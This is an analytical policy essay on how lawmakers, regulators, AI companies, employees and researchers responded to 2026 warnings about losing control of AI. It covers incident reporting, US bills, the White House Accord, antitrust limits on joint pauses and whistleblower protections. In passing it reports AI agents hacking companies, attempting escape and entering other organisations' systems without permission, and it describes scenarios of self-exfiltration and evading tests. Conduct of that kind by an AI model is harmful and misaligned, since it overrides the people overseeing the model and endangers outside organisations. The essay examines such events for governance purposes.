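Investigating the incidents that companies disclose can also discourage disclosure. Suppose a company that reports an incident faces an investigation that costs it $10 million, while a company that hides one loses $30 million if caught and nothing otherwise. Hiding the incident is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in three. If regulators were more lenient with companies that reported promptly, so that reporting cost only $3 million, hiding would be cheaper only when that chance was below one in ten.

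Some incidents are easier to hide than others. Hugging Face could notice a break-in on its own servers, so OpenAI would have struggled to hide that incident for long. When an agent tries to escape and fails, there is no victim outside the company, so outsiders are less likely to find out. Investigations are therefore most likely to discourage companies from reporting near misses, which regulators could use to spot a problem before anyone gets hurt.

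Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. AI regulators could offer similar protection to companies that report near misses, while keeping the power to punish those that hide serious harm. Evaluators embedded in the companies would also help, because they make hidden problems more likely to be found.

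There is little evidence so far that the FTC's inquiry has stopped companies from disclosing incidents. Anthropic disclosed another incident on 10 September, after the inquiry had begun, and by the end of that month it had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission. But the FTC did not confirm the subpoenas until October, and California law already requires companies to report the most serious incidents. Any effect would be easier to see in voluntary reports during 2027.

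### What Chinese officials have said

On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering every stage of an AI system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay says that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten humanity's survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger wording on existential risk in such an authoritative publication.

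Officials can learn from an essay in a party journal which opinions are acceptable, but companies don't have to follow it. The planning agency's announcement is also only a statement of intent until a law follows. China has binding AI rules, including some on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, but those mostly cover the content produced by services offered to the public.

Chinese officials knew of the risk of losing control of AI before 2026, so American warnings that year can't have introduced the idea. A national standards committee had listed the risk in September 2024, and the State Council had put a draft AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023. The Qiushi essay's reference to models slipping out of control fits the American incidents, and it may show that news of them strengthened an existing worry. The essay is still evidence against the fear that Chinese officials treat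 American warnings only as a reason to race. It is weaker evidence of what the Chinese armed forces or AI companies think.

### The bills now in Congress

At the end of November, Amodei outlined an American law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a slower pace for frontier development in general, and his speed limit on self-improving AI. Within days, members of Congress published bills that contained several of these elements.

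*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

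The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's proposals. It would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release, so it would cover a system like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal agency that already evaluates some models, limit how quickly a company's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, so CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

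SAFE is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt development almost immediately. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, most of its rules would apply from the end of 2028. Amodei's forecast of an AI swarm that could take over the internet covers the period up to September 2027, more than a year earlier.

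| Response | Date | What it commits anyone to | Can anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Words | There is little to check |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 2025 | Binding reporting and disclosure | State officials can, though they rely heavily on company reports |
| Security Council session | September 2026 | Words | There is little to check |
| US-China incident channel | September 2026 | An agreement with no stated penalty | Only the two governments, when an incident happens |
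| White House Accord | September 2026, with dates added in December | Voluntary controls | Company-hired auditors, due by 31 December |
| FTC demands | Summer and autumn 2026 | Binding demands for information | The FTC can go to court |
| China's plan for faster legislation | November 2026 | Words until there is a law | Not yet |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER | December 2026 | Nothing until Congress passes them | Not yet |

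### Did the warnings cause any of this?

Between July and late September 2026, AI agents hacked into companies, employees resigned, chief executives asked for a slowdown and two presidents held a summit. A government that acted in October could have been responding to any of these. Officials' explanations, drafts written before the warnings and an exact timeline would help to show which events influenced it. A response that closely matched a request only the developers had made would suggest that their warnings played a part.

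The bills have the longest documented history. On 15 September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for evaluating AI. In their letter, quoted by Solender, they credited the recent hacking incidents, not the chief executives, with having "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. They had introduced the bill in September 2025, so events in 2026 cannot have inspired it.

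But "lingering doubts" suggests that the two senators had heard the argument before. Blumenthal chaired a Senate subcommittee on which Hawley was the senior Republican. Altman appeared before it in May 2023, and Amodei testified to it about AI risk that July, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two independent computer scientists. In September the two senators proposed a licensing system for advanced AI. This is fairly good evidence that early testimony can influence legislation years later, though it doesn't show how much of the influence came from the developers.

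Amodei's September essay came too late to have started that month's activity in the Senate. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill as early as the following week. Amodei published two days later. By 16 September the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The election calendar explains the lost opportunity better than the essay does, but there is no sign that the essay saved the bill.

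Employees seem to have had a quicker effect than executives. Solender says that several new efforts in Congress began in the week after current and former Anthropic and OpenAI staff spoke out, and that their warnings revived older proposals, such as one for a compulsory "kill switch". By then, two months had passed since the first incidents became public. The resignation may have given reporters a person to interview about events that had previously seemed technical. But Congress takes a long break in August, which could account for much of the delay.

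The hotline more likely came from existing diplomacy than from developers' warnings. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI risk in May 2024, and both governments described the November talks as the "next" exchange. Before the 2026 summit, economic officials from the two countries discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The Treasury secretary mentioned a possible notification mechanism before Altman asked the Security Council for secure channels, so Altman's speech can't have been the source of the idea. The summer's incidents may have made the hotline more urgent, and the minutes of the preparatory meetings would show whether anyone raised those incidents.

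*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that Zuckerberg thought of the Accord while talking to Johnson at the state dinner for Xi. Politico separately confirmed the account with five people familiar with the White House meeting. Zuckerberg circulated a draft and Huang gathered support for it. The passage about models hacking into systems points to the summer's incidents, which had affected three of the signatory companies. The idea of an external auditor could have come from Amodei's essay, published 17 days earlier, but outside audits are standard in business. Dated drafts of the text could settle whether Amodei or his staff influenced it.

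Miliband, by contrast, explicitly credited the developers. He told the Security Council that the company heads were saying governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." This is the clearest statement by an official that the warnings changed a government's intentions. So far, though, Britain has only promised a discussion at the G20, and its AI bill remains stalled.

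A narrower warning in December had a faster and more traceable result. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new findings about cryptography, the mathematics that protects online messages and payments, the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade encryption standards, Hashim and colleagues reported. The White House said the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The two statements are compatible, because organisations can take years to replace their encryption and should start before an attack is possible. In this case, the developers had new technical evidence, the agency understood it and the remedy already existed. Each of these conditions is met to a lesser degree for loss of control.

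This evidence supports a modest role for the developers' warnings. They probably helped lawmakers recognise the incidents as examples of a danger they had already heard about. There is much less evidence that the September warnings alone produced a policy that would not otherwise have existed. The developers also influenced events by disclosing the incidents, so attributing a policy to the incidents does not rule out the developers' influence.

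### Did the Accord replace stronger rules?

On the day of the Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can stop. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board that could set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents threatened national security. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

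Critics of the Accord can point to what happened outside the White House that afternoon. When reporters asked Johnson about legislation, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and promised only that Congress would keep deliberating. Trump said that the companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes him as treating the matter as settled. Politicians who don't want a law can now cite the Accord when someone demands one.

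The order of events makes it unlikely that the Accord killed Warner's bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between the parties had already stalled by early that morning. Johnson had signalled two weeks earlier that the House would not act before the election. Cruz gave reasons unrelated to the Accord. He thought the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, wanted a role for "independent judges", and insisted that federal standards address the patchwork of state laws. He also presented AI as a race with China. Zuckerberg's draft was already circulating, so Cruz may have known that a voluntary alternative was coming, but he had enough other objections to block the bill anyway.

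The Accord also didn't stop lawmakers from writing stronger bills. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in mid-September on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. Warner also promised to keep pushing his own bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). The Democrats' victory in the midterms probably accounts for some of this change, so the change doesn't show that the Accord helped.

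Some see the Accord as a first step, and its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into laws or regulations. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. The December deadlines give this view some support, since deadlines make it easier to see when a pledge has been broken. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the Accord and the hotline and asked for legislation that went well beyond them.

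Both sides can cite the voluntary promises AI companies made in July 2023. Biden's binding order followed three months later, which suggests that pledges can prepare the way for rules. Fifteen months after that, Trump revoked the order, which was easier to undo than a law would have been, leaving companies to decide which measures to keep.

The Accord could have more effect in 2027 than it did in September. Democrats will control Congress, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. He could cite the Accord as proof that a law is unnecessary. Undecided Republican senators may find that argument more convincing if the companies have hired auditors and met their deadlines, even if the audits are superficial.

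The signatories can influence whether the Accord leads to a law or takes the place of one. A company that regards the Accord as a start should have no objection to a law requiring the same four layers, since it has already agreed to adopt them and the law would also bind Microsoft and Amazon. Lobbying against such a law, or telling lawmakers that the Accord made it unnecessary, would be strong evidence that the company had signed to avoid regulation.

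## Do warnings help companies and researchers act together?

No law required AI companies to publish safety rules, but several did so or promised to. Anthropic published the first version of its rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published similar rules that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish rules of their own.

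Companies sometimes copy each other's caution, so a developer's warning could change how they compete even if lawmakers ignored it. Rivals and researchers also understand the evidence better than most lawmakers, and they can change their behavior within days.

### How one company's caution can spread

Amodei bases his "Race to the Top" on this kind of copying. He says customers and the media can pressure companies as recruits do, and that companies can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it is often implicit and decentralised.

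In the payoff model, such rewards are more effective once people believe the danger is real. Before the warning, a developer facing a careful rival gained 2.5 by racing for a prize worth 10, so recruits and customers would have had to reward caution with a quarter of the prize to cancel that gain. After the warning, a developer no longer gains by racing against a careful rival, and loses only 1.7 by taking care against a racing one. A reward above 1.7 would then make care the better choice whatever the rival did.

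A company can also use a public statement to tell rivals what it intends. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will hold back, and will hold back itself only if it is at least 63% sure. If 90% of rivals that mean to hold back would say so publicly, and 40% of those that don't would say the same, hearing the statement should raise the developer's estimate to 69%. If 80% of those that don't would say it, the estimate should rise only to 53%. Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, but they gave up little by agreeing, so 53% is probably closer to what their rivals should have concluded.

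Rivals may copy only the least demanding parts of a practice. A recruit can easily see whether a company publishes risk reports, but not whether it skipped a week of testing. OpenAI followed Anthropic in allowing embedded evaluators, but kept the right to request publication delays. Companies can also copy each other's carelessness. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic's proposals allow it to weaken its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

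A leading company that draws rivals towards its safety practices also pushes them to match its next model. Hashim describes another part of Anthropic's strategy, in which a leading company gains a place in policy discussions in Washington and uses it to argue for adequate rules. He thinks Anthropic's draft bill put the company's business interests first. So far, rivals have visibly copied mostly policies, reports and the use of evaluators. There is no clear case of a company training its models more slowly because recruits preferred a competitor that did.

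### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree on pace

Companies that all want to slow down may still break the law by agreeing to do so. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

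If a court did weigh benefits and harms, it might still refuse to count safety as a benefit. An engineers' association once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. But a company would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

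The legal risk depends on how companies arrange a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. A contract to pause together carries the greatest risk, while separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend. Felstead points out that commitments, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but are also evidence of an agreement.

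Public warnings can also become evidence. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They argue that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

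Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. The complaint, which contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses, cites Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption from competition law, and a statement by OpenAI's policy chief that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

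American courts don't treat rivals as conspirators merely for following each other's public moves, so the lawsuit may depend largely on whether these exchanges amounted to an agreement. Whatever the outcome, the lawsuit gives companies a reason to say less about their intentions, which makes it harder for them to build trust.

### What government permission would change

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. The FTC and the Justice Department could publish guidance on which joint safety measures they would accept, and the Justice Department can also say whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Neither step would prevent private lawsuits or bind state attorneys general. Congress could go further by exempting certain agreements from antitrust law. If a law instead required every developer to stop at a specified level of danger, the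 companies wouldn't need an agreement.

Officials have mostly been wary of cooperation between AI companies. In April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said companies shouldn't run "afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for regulation, though he was giving his personal opinion (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026).

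According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, and the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse". Some senators did support an exemption and had tried to add one to a defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

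There are good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Each could have built cleaner cars, but the agreement removed the competitive pressure to do so. AI companies allowed to discuss the pace of development could similarly agree to spend less on safety, or to delay the products customers most want. An antitrust exemption would therefore need to specify what companies may discuss and let officials see the discussions.

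Most of the competition experts featured in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One preferred direct regulation of AI, because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Another suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law.

The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already lets companies do more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Companies therefore take much less legal risk by jointly asking the government to limit the pace of AI development than by agreeing among themselves to limit it.

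### What companies already share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum helps members develop common ways to test models, and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and worrying capabilities.

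Under such an agreement, one company can warn another about a trick that defeats its safeguards before anyone uses it for harm. The warning passes privately between experts, who can check it and act on it quickly. Sharing it rarely gives away a commercial lead, and the company that receives it does not have to slow down. The Forum cannot make a member pause.

Uncertainty about antitrust law can still discourage companies from cooperating on security. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* criticizes American companies for not working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models' abilities through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Lawfare suggests modelling a new law on the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. That would help companies exchange warnings, but it wouldn't settle whether they can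 agree on the pace of AI development.

### When one company's safeguards fail

Companies' safety policies mostly describe how each will prevent a disaster. Mengesha argues that the policies include too little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, an AI model might copy itself out of a company's control but fail to improve itself, or a cyberattack might disable a biological laboratory's safety procedures. The policies have no clear triggers or response plans for such cases, so people might first discuss them during a crisis.

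Mengesha blames the companies' incentives. Everyone benefits from good preparation, but the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost. A company that states in advance exactly when it would stop also loses room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

Uncertainty about the danger makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must contribute enough money to avoid a shared catastrophe, and says that cooperation collapses when players are unsure where the threshold is or what would happen beyond it. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's 2012 experiment supports only the claim about where the threshold is. Players who knew the threshold nearly always avoided the catastrophe, even if they were unsure how bad it would be. When players were unsure of the threshold, the assurance game turned back into a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation collapsed.

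For developers, this suggests that evidence of which capability or test result marks the danger point may improve coordination more than another description of how bad a disaster would be. But players in an experiment face simpler choices than companies do, and nobody knows where the danger point lies for AI.

Mengesha proposes a public register of response plans. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

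After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training on their own schedules. A register of companies' plans, filed with a public authority, would have let each check beforehand whether the other intended to stop after such an incident. A register would probably carry less legal risk than a pact between the companies because each would file its own plan, although access to rivals' plans could still raise competition concerns. The proposal is untested, and companies would have an incentive to file vague plans.

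### Employees who discover that they agree

Suppose 100 researchers all privately think their company is moving too fast. One will say so even if nobody else has, another will speak after one colleague has, a third after two have, and so on. Soon all 100 have spoken. But if the second researcher had also needed two colleagues to go first, only one person would have spoken, even though everybody agreed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this pattern in 1978, using a riot as his example.

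An open letter that publishes every name at once spares signatories the risk of going first. The July 2026 letter on pacing did this for people at rival companies. Some signatories then used blunter language than the letter's. According to Axios, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said people had to coordinate to survive it.

The letter came about six weeks before Amodei's essay on pacing. That timing is consistent with employees having influenced their leaders, but the Hugging Face break-in had already shaken Altman. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that companies might have to pace development.

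Employees have bargaining power because few people can do their jobs. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. This showed the staff's power, but they used it to reverse a decision by the board responsible for the company's safety mission. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the dispute had put in doubt. Warnings can therefore help employees act together for caution only if enough of them value caution more than what they would give up for it.

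### Is it better to leave or to stay?

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of human extinction, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. People who stayed also spoke about the danger. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, although he thought current models posed little risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

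On 8 October Bengio called on safety-minded staff to leave frontier developers. If enough of them did, companies would find it harder to build the next model or to present themselves as careful. A resignation is also stronger evidence of concern than a statement alone, because the employee gives up a salary and often shares. But someone who was going to leave anyway gives up much less, so outsiders could better judge a resignation if they knew how much the employee gave up.

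Opponents argue that departures leave less cautious people in charge. Suppose 60 people in a team of 100 want to slow down. If 30 of them resign, their share of the team falls from 60% to 43%. The economist Albert Hirschman similarly argued in 1970 that an organisation loses its strongest internal critics when the people who care most about quality leave first. Robinson's successor may write OpenAI's safety reports just as honestly, but outsiders will find it hard to tell.

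Past departures provide evidence both for and against leaving. In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI resigned. OpenAI dissolved the team and kept developing more powerful models. One of them, Jan Leike, continued his research at Anthropic, which also strengthened another company in the AI race. Coxon's resignation drew public attention to the danger and was followed by new activity in Congress. A well-known researcher with important information may do more good by leaving and speaking publicly, while someone who can block a dangerous release may do more by staying. Researchers who leave can also work for an independent evaluator or a government institute.

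On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases. The report doesn't establish how common these fears are, but it makes anyone who has them less likely to feel alone.

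### What protects an employee who warns outsiders?

The law protects some warnings much better than others. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and the largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they don't cover going to a journalist.

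An engineer outside the safety team may have to rely on an older Californian law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. This law is less useful for AI, because much of what worries researchers doesn't break any law. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, federal law also protects its staff if they report that the company has misled investors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI workers nationwide, but campaigners were still asking the Senate for whistleblower protections in September 2026.

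The European Union's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, go further in one respect. They can protect someone who goes public if officials failed to act on an earlier report or if the danger is imminent. In most other cases, an employee who warns the public risks losing their job and facing legal action for revealing secrets. Companies could reduce that risk by promising not to punish employees who raise safety concerns in good faith.

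### Scientific agreement across borders

Researchers have found it easier than governments to agree across borders. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in July, came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The steering committee included Bengio, Stuart Russell, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

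They agreed on research priorities in four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them in use and making society more resilient. Resilience was a separate area for the first time, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Urgent tasks included developing tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. A companion report set out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people should be able to interrupt the agents.

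Agreement was possible partly because competitors lose little by sharing much of this research. In Askell and colleagues' terms, each side is exposed to only a small loss if the other doesn't reciprocate. An American company that publishes a better test for deception gives a Chinese rival little help in overtaking it, and gains if the rival uses the test. The cooperation also began with a meeting in April 2025, before the warnings of September 2026.

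The Consensus describes itself as a statement of research priorities, not a policy document. It acknowledges that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability, since existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. The public also learns little from a list of research priorities about how much danger its contributors see. Most of the researchers who contributed in Singapore have no authority to stop a company's training run, whereas the biologists who called for a pause in 1974 could stop their own experiments.
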